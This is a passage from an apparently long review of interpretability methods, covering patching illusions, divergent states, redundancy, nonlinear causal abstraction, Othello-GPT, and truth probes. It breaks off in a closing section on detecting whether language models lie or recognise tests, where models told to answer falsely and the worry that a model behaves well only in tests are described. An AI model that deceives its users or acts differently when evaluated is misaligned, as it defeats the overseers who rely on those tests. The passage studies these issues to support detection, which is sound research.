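Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, disagree. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they say that Makelov and colleagues found facts about distributed representations. They argue that ordinary activations also vary along dimensions that later layers don't use, so a good direction may overlap with those dimensions.

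Wu and colleagues' main counterexample is a network that Makelov and colleagues built themselves. It has hidden activations (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, so it copies x to the output, apparently through the third unit. Wu and colleagues split the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that the output weights read, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that they don't, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching the third unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When they patch only the part that the weights read, they get 1.8, an increase 20% as large. By this test, the legitimate unit would count as an illusion.

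The 20% depends on leaving the read part shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, the patched activations are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the loss in this example, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. Even with rescaling, the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network. The network has only one output, so the read part of any direction that affects that output points the same way, and the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too. The test could separate them in GPT-2, where the block has many outputs.

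Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the block's direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They argue that a fall in preference can mislead. For example, if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the preference is gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already defended measuring the fall in preference in their original paper. They argued that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components with an effect of this size would change the answer.

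One could also say that the layer in the two-unit example represents truth twice, with effects that normally cancel. Patching along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −1), which moves the output in the opposite direction. Makelov and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out such a double representation in GPT-2. They consider it unlikely because it would require near-perfect cancellation in block after block, and because the directions appear even with random weights.

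The reply shows that overlap with unread dimensions is not enough to dismiss a direction, but it doesn't explain the result for the whole block. Giving the block exactly the state it would have had if the names had come in the other order did not move the model towards the other name. That result is better evidence about what the model uses on ordinary inputs than a patch along one direction chosen for its effect.

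### States the network never produces by itself

No input to the two-unit network produces the patched state (0, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such states divergent and show how easily they arise. Suppose the ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both ordinary states, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

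Grant and colleagues tested three common methods of editing a model's internal states: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. With all three, the edited states were further from ordinary states than two samples of ordinary states were from each other.

Divergence is sometimes harmless. If later layers depend only on the sign of an activation, raising it from 2 to 5 may create an unusual state without affecting those layers. But an unusual state can also activate units that are normally inactive. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a layer has three ReLUs, and the network classifies an input as A if their sum is above 0. One kind of A input activates the first unit, and the other kind activates the second. The two kinds of B input activate none of the units, and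 no ordinary input activates the third.

They then add the average difference between A and B states to each kind of B state, and the network classifies both as A. For one kind, this happens through the first unit, as it does for some real A inputs. For the other, which accounts for half of the edit's successes, only the third unit becomes active, and the network never reaches A that way without the edit.

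When Grant and colleagues move the edited state to the nearest mixture of ordinary A states, the network stops classifying it as A. This only weakly supports their conclusion that the divergence caused the effect, because the nearest mixture lies exactly halfway between the two kinds of A state, and no input produces that state either. The same correction would also undo the edit that worked through the first unit.

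A divergent state may also have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a signal from the context that favours it. The edited state still leads to A when this signal is weak, but it leads to C when the signal exceeds 0.75. Without the edit, no signal below 1 would lead to C. A researcher who tested only weak signals would miss this change.

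One remedy is to penalise divergence while searching for the subspace. Grant and colleagues did this by pulling each edited state towards the average of ordinary states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the share of swaps that worked. In small artificial networks, subspaces with less divergence also worked better on classes outside their training set. Grant and colleagues caution that the penalty reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of activating normally inactive routes.

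Divergence also explains why steering can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, h′ = h + αw. In the two-unit network, adding 1 to unit b always changes the output, although b never varies on ordinary inputs and so carries no concept. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction. To show that the model uses the direction for a concept, a researcher also needs evidence that ordinary activations vary along it with the concept, and that changes within the ordinary range are enough to affect the output. Grant and colleagues note that some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

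Edits to a model's factual knowledge raise the same problem. The ROME method, for example, changes one weight matrix to make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in a feed-forward block, and that intervention has almost no effect without the unread part of the direction. A successful edit is enough for someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the model used that block to recall the fact.

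### Redundancy and self-repair

A layer might have two units that carry the same concept, so that h₁ = h₂ = 1 when it is true and h₁ = h₂ = 0 when it is false. The output is max(h₁, h₂). When the concept is true, setting either unit to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other is still 1. A researcher who removes one unit at a time will find that neither removal changes the output, even though the output depends only on these two units. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when several causes are present and each would have been enough to produce it.

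Removing both units reveals the dependence, and so does setting h₁ to 1 in a false case, which raises the output from 0 to 1. Each unit is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a high output, so a researcher who tested only for necessity would miss both.

Inserting a value can also fail. Suppose three units all carry the same value, either +1 or −1, and the model answers "yes" if their sum is positive. Changing one unit never changes the answer, because the other two still determine the sign of the sum. But the sum moves from 3 to 1 or from −3 to −1, so a measure of the model's preference would detect an effect that a count of changed answers would miss. This supports Makelov and colleagues' choice of measure, even if one doubts their choice of direction.

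Wu and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 when they used distributed alignment search to switch the signal for name order. Patching one direction in the running total after layer 8 gave the predicted answer in about 70% of cases, and patching the output of that layer's attention block gave it in 48%. Patching individual heads in the layer gave it in 0%, and patching the two most important heads together gave it in less than 20%. Testing one head at a time would have suggested that none of them carried the signal. Testing combinations takes a lot of compute, because GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and far more larger groups.

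A network can also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score difference between the right name and the wrong one, but removing it lowers the difference only from 3.5 to 3. Later components must have made up 1.5 of the missing 2. The original study of the name task found "backup" heads in GPT-2 that behave somewhat like the heads that normally copy the right name. Hu and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda's finding that later components partly compensate for removed heads, by an amount that varies across inputs. The average effect of removing a head may therefore be small even if the effect on some sentences is large.

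Compensation can also occur without a backup component, because many transformers rescale the running total to a standard size before computing the output. If removing a head shrinks the total from length 10 to length 8, rescaling makes everything that remains 10/8 = 1.25 times as large as it would have been with the head in place. Any other component that favours the right name then contributes more to the output.

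Recording later activations helps to distinguish self-repair from overdetermination. In the max network, removing the first unit leaves the second unit's value unchanged, whereas self-repair requires something later to change. A researcher can also hold all later components at their original values, which isolates the head's direct contribution to the output. But this creates another state that the network would not produce by itself, since those components would normally respond to the removal.

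### When almost any explanation fits

Distributed alignment search, as described in the previous section, swaps a linear subspace. But a model might encode a concept nonlinearly, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. A more general version passes the activations through an invertible function φ, replaces some entries of φ(h) with the corresponding entries of φ(h*), and applies the inverse of φ to the result.

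If φ can be any invertible function, the method loses its value as evidence. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task can then be a causal abstraction of any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so no information about the input is lost.
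- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers swaps between states that come from actual inputs, which are the swaps researchers normally test. It applies even to an absurd algorithm for subject–verb agreement. The algorithm first computes whether "the subject is plural" and "the sentence has an even number of words" are both true or both false, then uses that answer and the number of words to choose the verb. It always gives the right verb. Because each activation vector identifies its sentence, φ can work like a lookup table that computes the first step's answer for every sentence. After a swap, the inverse of φ can select an activation vector that leads to the verb the algorithm requires. All the swaps then succeed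 because of what φ computes, so their success doesn't show that the model uses the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues learned such maps in practice for Pythia models on the task of choosing between two names. With an eight-layer neural network as φ, almost all swaps worked for the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, including before training began, although the model started to learn the task only at around step 3,000. They could also align the algorithm with models that never learned the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover because it assumes a network that solves the task.

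Flexible maps can also erase differences between layers. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of inputs match in the same way, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. This difference disappeared with the nonlinear map. A claim that a variable is present in one layer and absent from another may therefore depend on the choice of map.

Several explanations may fit even without such flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that different subnetworks could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one subnetwork could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also be aligned with the same network, and one algorithm with different subspaces. For example, "exactly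 one of A and B is true" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

This result assumes a fixed behaviour to explain and the field's own criteria. It comes from tiny networks, so we can't infer from it how many explanations would meet those criteria in a language model. But a lack of data didn't cause the difficulty, since Méloux and colleagues could examine every candidate. Joshi and colleagues conclude more generally that evidence identifies a class of explanations that the available tests cannot distinguish. A new kind of intervention may distinguish some of these explanations.

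Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that researchers need not allow arbitrary maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the success of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability, so it depended on what the model had learned. The theorem also establishes only that a suitable φ exists, not that one learned from limited data will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it mostly failed.

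These restrictions give the claim some content again, because a linear map fitted to one set of names could easily have failed to predict the effect of swaps on other names, or could have predicted it almost as well in an untrained copy of the model. But restricting φ to linear maps assumes that the model encodes the concept linearly, which isn't true of every concept. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case but say that they cannot formally justify the preference. Some linear maps also had a higher success rate than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task. Researchers adopted this method partly to avoid the dispute about how powerful a probe should be, but the same dispute applies to it.

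Simple maps and new test sentences don't protect against the subspace illusion either. Makelov and colleagues used the simplest possible map, a single direction in the feed-forward block, and tested it on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. A different control, replacing the whole block, exposed the illusion.

### Checks for successful and failed interventions

When a patch along a direction succeeds, researchers should also replace the whole component that contains that direction. If only the partial patch works, they need to explain why the rest of the component normally cancels its effect. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the running total, because every update at a token position passes through it. The direction they found there had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the name-choosing heads are most sensitive. Identical directions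 would have a similarity of 1, and two random directions would have a similarity about 0.03 away from 0. This evidence came from the heads' weights and attention, so it didn't depend on whether the patch had changed the answer.

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edited states lie from ordinary ones and repeating the edit in varied contexts. They also suggest checking which units the edit activates. If a unit is inactive for every ordinary sentence with a plural subject but becomes active when an edit to the model's state marks the subject as plural, the resulting plural verb is poor evidence about how the model normally chooses verbs.

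Researchers who learn a subspace or map should repeat the whole search on copies of the network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes for probes. Training a map on the real network and then applying it to a random one would be too easy a test, because a flexible map can adapt to any network it is trained on. The test sentences should differ from the training sentences in content as well as wording, since Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences with familiar names.

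A failed intervention needs a positive control, like the one Sion used for probes. The researcher should show that the same edit, at the same strength, changes the output when it targets something the model is known to use. If it does, the researcher should then remove suspected copies together, insert the opposite value as well as remove the original, and measure changes in the model's preference between answers as well as changes in the answer itself. In the max network, removing both units at once would refute the conclusion that neither matters.

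## What do matches and mismatches between decoded content and behaviour show?

Most of the interventions described so far try to push a model that answers correctly into a particular error, but the errors a model makes without any editing are also evidence. Suppose a probe decodes "garden" from a model's internal state and the model answers "garden", but the right answer is "kitchen". If the state were merely correlated with the truth, we would not expect it to agree with the model's answer on something false. When the decoded value is the same as the value the model acts on, whether true or false, we call this a content match, and when the two differ, a mismatch.

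### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a philosophy paper, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

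She takes these criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. She treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation, so she doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. Her contribution is to turn each criterion into a test that uses probes.

The test for information is whether a probe succeeds on new inputs. Let H(Z) be our uncertainty about property Z before we see the activations h, and H(Z|h) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information I(Z;h). A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, can't fall below H(Z|h). Therefore

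I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss.

If Z has two equally common values, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about Z.

Whether the model uses the property is harder to test, because nobody knows how the later layers extract it. Harding uses probes to represent the ways they might extract it. Her ablation has to make the predictions of every successful and plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Which probes are plausible depends on the network. One might, for example, allow only linear probes, or only the smallest probe that reaches a given accuracy.

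Ablating the property must then make the output worse in the way we would expect if the model used that property. If a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "The man with the children", ablating the subject's number should move both towards 50%. A shift to "was" would not count, because "was" is also singular.

To test for misrepresentation, Harding uses inputs that the model gets wrong. The researcher edits the state so that the probes' predictions move towards the property's true value, again leaving other properties alone, and checks whether the output improves. In her example, BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical and rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that BERT has mistaken the noun "waltzes" for a verb. If so, an edit that moves the probes' predictions from "verb" to "noun" should raise the probability BERT gives to "grammatical".

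Patching in a state from another sentence is a less direct test of this hypothesis. It shows what BERT would do if it had the state it has for the other sentence. Harding points out that to treat that state as the correct value, we must already assume that BERT represents the other sentence correctly.

### Why it matters that a state can be wrong

Without the third criterion, it is hard to say what a state is about. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpretability, gives a standard example from philosophy. Someone sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. The cow causes the same internal state that a horse would. If a state means whatever it correlates with, this one means "horse, or cow at night", so it was correct about the cow and could never be wrong about anything that regularly causes it.

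In an example from Baker and colleagues, a person puts on prism glasses that flip the image and reaches left for an object on the right. The visual system's states carry as much information about the object's position as before, so a probe trained on the new states could decode the position perfectly. We can explain the error only by looking at how the brain uses those states to guide the hand.

Philosophers disagree about why a thought that is triggered by horses, and sometimes by cows at night, means "horse" and not "horse, or cow at night". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask a similar question about AI models, namely what makes a vector represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. A dialogue in the paper presents an answer based on function. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it stops, because ancestral hearts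 helped animals survive by pumping blood. Similarly, a direction in a network could represent horses if training optimised it to be active when horses are present, even if it sometimes responds to cows.

A commenter on the dialogue prefers to judge the state by the observer's predictions. If the observer confidently expects to see a horse when someone shines a torch on the animal, the state was wrong. If the observer gives equal odds to brown fur and black-and-white spots, the state may mean "horse, or cow at night". This answer is easier to test in a network, since researchers can observe what later layers do with a state but often know little about what training selected it for. Harding similarly counts a state as incorrect if it typically leads later layers to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks.

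### An invented error trial

Suppose a model reads 1,000 short stories in which people move between a kitchen and a garden, and it has to say where Anna is at the end. It gets 100 wrong. A linear probe, trained on other stories to predict Anna's true location, gives these results:

| | Probe reads the true location | Probe reads the wrong location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers correctly | 855 | 45 | 900 |
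| Model answers wrongly | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The probe is wrong on 80% of the model's errors but on only 5% of its correct answers. Since there are only two locations, the probe and the model name the same room whenever both are wrong. The probe therefore agrees with the model's answer in 855 + 80 = 935 stories, or 93.5%, but with the truth in only 87.5%, even though it was trained to predict where Anna is.

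A probe might instead read a state that correlates with the truth but has no connection to the model's answer, such as a leftover count of how often the word "garden" appears. If this probe were also wrong in 12.5% of the stories, and its errors were independent of the model's, it would be wrong on about 12 or 13 of the model's 100 errors, whereas the real probe was wrong on 80. It would agree with the model's answer in only 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 80% of the stories. The real probe's results are therefore strong evidence against an unrelated correlate, and they are what we would expect if the model used the probed state.

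But matching errors don't prove that the model uses what the probe decodes. Suppose an early layer wrongly encodes Anna's location as the garden and adds this to the running total. Later layers copy it to two places, A and B. If the probe reads A and the answer depends only on B, the probe's errors will match the model's errors even though A has no effect on the answer.

The model and the probe may even make their errors separately. Suppose that 125 of the stories are misleading, perhaps because Anna leaves a room and comes back. The model gets 80% of these wrong, which accounts for all 100 of its errors. The probe also gets 80% of them wrong, independently of the model, and it misreads 25 of the other 875 stories. Both are then wrong on 80 stories (125 × 0.8 × 0.8). The probe alone is wrong on 45, made up of 20 misleading stories and the 25 others. These numbers match the table.

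Harding's corrective edit can distinguish these explanations from use. In the 80 stories where both were wrong, the researcher sets A to "kitchen" or "garden", whichever is true, and leaves B and everything else unchanged. The model should then get most of these stories right if its answer depends on A, but still get them all wrong if A is an unused copy. Correcting the early layer would not distinguish the two cases, because it would change both A and B. Setting A to the wrong room in the 855 stories where both were right should produce errors if the model uses A.

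If correcting A does nothing, A may still be one of several redundant copies, so the researcher should also correct B alone and then both together. (Whether a match also helps to locate the basis of a capacity is a separate question, for a later section.)

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to show that a network acts on a decoded state uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and all trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so its current colour can't be read directly from a list of who played where.

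Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It was given only the list of squares played and trained to predict the next one. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also trained a version on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its predictions were illegal 0.02% of the time in testing, so memorised games can't explain the result.

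Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that such a probe may have computed the board itself. The same kind of probe was wrong on over 25% of squares when trained on the random network, so it could not have computed the board alone. It could still have completed a calculation that the model had only begun.

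Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, identified what the probe had been adding. They relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% when the labels were black, white and empty. Always guessing the most common colour for that square at that point in the game was correct for 61.8% of squares.

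The labels matter so much because a disc's colour depends on a product, like the output h₁·h₂ of the earlier toy network. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and Black's turn is +1 and White's is −1, then a disc is black when its label times the turn is +1. The nonlinear probe evidently converted "mine" and "yours" into colours.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks the probes against a stricter baseline, which predicts each square from summaries of the moves that don't include which discs were flipped. The richest summary is equivalent to the board with no discs ever flipped, so any accuracy a probe achieves beyond it must come from information about the flips. The paper concludes that the claim about an internal board holds most strongly with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

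To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues picked a square and changed the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had N legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among the model's N most probable moves, plus the legal moves missing from them. Half of their 2,000 test cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler edit, adding a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer.

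| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

After an edit, the internal board no longer matches the real game, and the model predicts moves that are legal on the edited board. General damage would be unlikely to produce the right set of moves so reliably. Some of the edited boards can't occur in any game, so in those cases the model can't have been recalling a game with that position. These boards do raise the previous section's worry about states that a network never produces by itself, but if the edit worked through some abnormal route, the model would probably get more of the moves wrong.

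These errors were induced, whereas Harding's test involves correcting errors that the model makes unaided. The model trained on random games makes too few unaided errors for a useful trial. Li and colleagues also trained a model on championship games, which would be a better candidate because its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time.

The edits show that the model uses a record of the board, but they don't show that it uses one particular copy. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing five layers in a row. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change did not last until they repeated it in later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that the model may still use information left over from earlier layers, or may repair its own computation.

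### Does Othello-GPT hold one coherent board?

Nanda and colleagues found that OthelloGPT's provisional predictions sometimes contain exactly the legal moves at an earlier layer than the first at which their probes get all 64 squares of the board right. This starts at about move 30, halfway through the game, and happens more often as the game goes on. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account of how the model works, which is that it updates its internal board and then uses the board to predict legal moves. If that were the whole story, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves.

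A model might not need the whole board to find the legal moves, so Nanda and colleagues tried requiring only 90% of the squares, and then only the squares that make each legal move possible. The legal moves still sometimes came before the required squares. Yet edits to the board worked in this half of the game too, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one way to find legal moves. Late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are playable, a simpler rule may often be enough, and the model may then use the board to refine its predictions.

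*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether models trained on Othello use the board in new tasks. It fine-tunes them on small sets of randomly generated outputs and examines how they extrapolate. A model that relied on the board should, for example, treat two move lists alike if they lead to the same position. The models predicted legal moves nearly 100% of the time in their original task, but their extrapolations didn't follow the board. This counts against a general-purpose board that the model uses whatever the task, but it doesn't conflict with the edits, which concern the prediction of legal moves.

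*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits show the model learned a representation of the board that plays a role in its predictions, but argues that calling this a "world model" doesn't support the further claim that the model understands the game. The results also fit a more general hypothesis in Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026). Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often have an internal model of their subject, but their competence tends to be spread over fragments that are each reliable only locally.

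### Four readings of a mismatch

In the trial with Anna, the probe and the answer disagreed in 65 stories. In 45 the probe was wrong and the answer right, and in 20 it was the other way round. It is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't use the state, or even that it "knows" one thing and says another. A mismatch has at least four possible explanations, which predict different results when a researcher edits the state:

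| Explanation | What an edit to the state should do |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the state. | Nothing later changes, whatever the task. |
| The model uses the state for something else. | This answer stays the same, but another output or a later step changes. |
| A later step overrides the state. | The next layers change, but the effect is gone by the output. |
| The probe mislabels the state. | The answer changes, but in a way that fits a different reading of the state. |

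If Li and colleagues had edited only one layer of Othello-GPT, later layers might have overridden the edit, leaving an internal board with the new colour but moves that fitted the old one. To detect this, researchers have to look at the layers between the edit and the output. Harding suggests applying the model's own output step to each layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. If an edit changes that prediction at layer 12 but not at layer 20, it had an effect that was reversed between those layers, and the researcher can look for the cause.

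Mislabelling is easy to overlook because the probe's output is the only evidence of what the state contains. The linear probes for black and white were wrong on a fifth or more of the squares. Anyone who trusted them would have found many positions in which Othello-GPT seemed to predict legal moves from an incorrect board, when the model's board was correct and the probes had mislabelled it. Training several kinds of probe helps to detect mislabelling, as does checking whether mismatches cluster in inputs unlike the probe's training data.

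More than one of these explanations can apply at once, and different mismatches in the same experiment may have different causes. In the 20 stories where the probe was right and the answer was wrong, the model may have made its mistake after the probed layer. The next section discusses mismatches in which a truth probe outputs "true" while the model follows an instruction to lie.

### Separate features for the concept and the answer

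Sometimes a model can usefully represent a concept without expressing it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform…". A model may represent the message as toxic and still predict a harmless word such as "removed". An ordinary attribution graph traces the features that led to "removed", so it may leave out the ones that represent the toxicity.

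Their method, concept-targeted attribution, builds the same kind of graph but traces the features that led to a probe's score. For each prompt, Palit and colleagues made one graph for the probe and one for the next token. They then removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, those that appeared only in the token's graph, or those in both. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, in which the average probe score was 102.52 for toxicity and 41.87 for truthfulness before any removal:

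| Features removed | Toxicity: change in probe score | Toxicity: next token changed | Truthfulness: change in probe score | Truthfulness: next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's graph | −61.24 | 0% | −12.03 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | −0.70 | 100% | −0.03 | 100% |
| In both graphs | −66.02 | 38% | −38.94 | 67% |

For toxicity, Palit and colleagues could cut the probe's score by more than half without changing the next token, and they could change the token in every case with almost no effect on the score. They call this a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for two functions that researchers can disrupt independently. The dissociation was weaker for truthfulness, where the score depended mostly on the shared features. They suggest that checking facts uses more of the computation that also produces the answer.

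The results show that a concept can be decodable because of features that have no effect on the next word, but they are weaker evidence that the model has two separate circuits. Palit and colleagues chose each group of features because it contributed to one target and not the other, so some separation was expected if the attributions were accurate. The shared features were also substantial, and removing them lowered the toxicity score more than removing the probe's own features did. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph for truthfulness changed neither the score nor the token, so there was no double dissociation for that concept.

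We also can't tell from the results whether the toxicity features are unused or used for something else, because the experiment recorded only whether the most probable next token changed. The features might affect what the model writes several words later, such as whether it condemns the message or how it answers a question about it. They might also make "removed" somewhat more probable without changing which token is most probable. A researcher could call the features unused only after removing them and finding none of these effects.

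### Which of two correlated concepts is the state about?

In most stories about Anna, the room she is in may also be the last room mentioned. A state that tracks the last room mentioned would then usually match her location, and it would also match the model's errors if the model often answered with that room. The error trial therefore can't show whether the state represents Anna's location or the last room mentioned. Even a successful edit might not show this, because changing the state from "kitchen" to "garden" would change the answer in either case.

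Stories in which Anna's location differs from the last room mentioned can show which of the two the model's state represents. In "Anna went to the kitchen. Ben went to the garden", Anna is in the kitchen, but the last room mentioned is the garden. The researcher first needs to train the probe on stories in which the two rooms differ half of the time, since otherwise the probe itself may confuse them. If the state represents Anna's location, the probe should decode "kitchen". If it decodes "garden", and the model also outputs that Anna is in the garden, the model is probably using the last room as a shortcut.

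Editing the state can then test whether it represents Anna's location or the last room mentioned. Suppose the researcher changes it from "kitchen" to "garden" and asks what Anna can see and which room the story mentioned last. If the state represents Anna's location, the first answer should change from "the stove" to "the flowers" and the second should stay the same. If it represents the last room mentioned, the second answer should change, and the first should change only if the model uses that room to infer where Anna is.

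Harding distinguishes concepts that are correlated in the data from concepts that share the same activations. Either can happen without the other. Test cases in which the concepts vary independently deal with the correlation, but when concepts share activations, an edit to one must also leave the other unchanged. If no edit can do this, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

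Othello-GPT shows how much can depend on the choice of cases. On Black's turns, every black disc is "mine" and every white disc is "yours", so a researcher who looked only at those turns couldn't tell whether a direction meant "black" or "mine". On White's turns, "mine" means white, so the researcher can test the direction by adding it for one square. The model should then predict the moves that would be legal with a white disc there if the direction means "mine", or with a black disc there if it means "black".

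## Do language models use the truth and test-awareness concepts decoded from them?

Safety researchers make strong claims about truth and test-awareness, which are harder to check than claims about Othello, where the rules determine which moves should become legal after a researcher edits a disc on the model's internal board. They hope to decode whether a statement is true so they can catch a model that lies. Whether the model can tell it is being tested matters because a model that behaves well only in tests would make those tests worthless.

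### Truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), Marks and Tegmark ran Llama 2 models on simple factual statements and subtracted the average activation over the false ones from the average over the true ones. The resulting direction also separated true from false statements on other topics. They gave a model a list of statements labelled as true or false, ending with an unlabelled one, and added the direction to the activations while the model processed that last statement. This made the model more likely to label false statements as true, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. Directions from logistic regression classified statements about equally well but had less effect on the model's labels.

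These truth directions often failed on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Italy". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained why in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They found that, approximately,

h = μ + τt_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is an average activation, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction along which truth reverses its sign under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns t_G + t_P. Along that direction, true negated statements score higher than false ones by 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²), which is negative if t_P is the longer vector. The probe then gets negated statements backwards. Training on both kinds of statement allows the researcher to separate t_G from t_P.

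Marks and Tegmark's edits changed the model's labels as we would expect if the edited representation encodes whether a statement is true. But because the task calls for honest labels, we would expect the same change if the representation encodes whether the answer is "true". To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a task in which a true statement calls for the answer "false".

### What does the probe read when the model has to lie?

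Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements to label "True" or "False", with instructions that were truthful (answer truthfully), deceptive (answer falsely) or neutral. In all three conditions, linear probes could predict the answer that the instruction called for, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The models' representations of truth also changed under the instruction to answer falsely.

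It is tempting to conclude that the models know the truth and say the opposite. A mismatch between a probe and an answer has several other possible explanations, as the previous section described, and here even the probe's label is ambiguous. Under the instruction to lie, every true statement calls for "False" and every false one for "True". A probe for the requested answer is therefore a truth probe with its sign reversed, and no accuracy score from this condition alone can tell the two apart. A probe might also detect whether a statement agrees with what the prompt says. Three prompts about the false statement "Rome is in France" would separate these readings:

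| Prompt | Is the statement true? | Requested answer | Does the prompt support the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer truthfully | No | "False" | No |
| Answer falsely | No | "True" | No |
| A story sets Rome in France; answer truthfully about the real world | No | "False" | Yes |

If the probe detects truth, its score should be low for all three prompts. If it detects the requested answer instead, the score should change on the second prompt, and if it detects agreement with the prompt, the score should change on the third.

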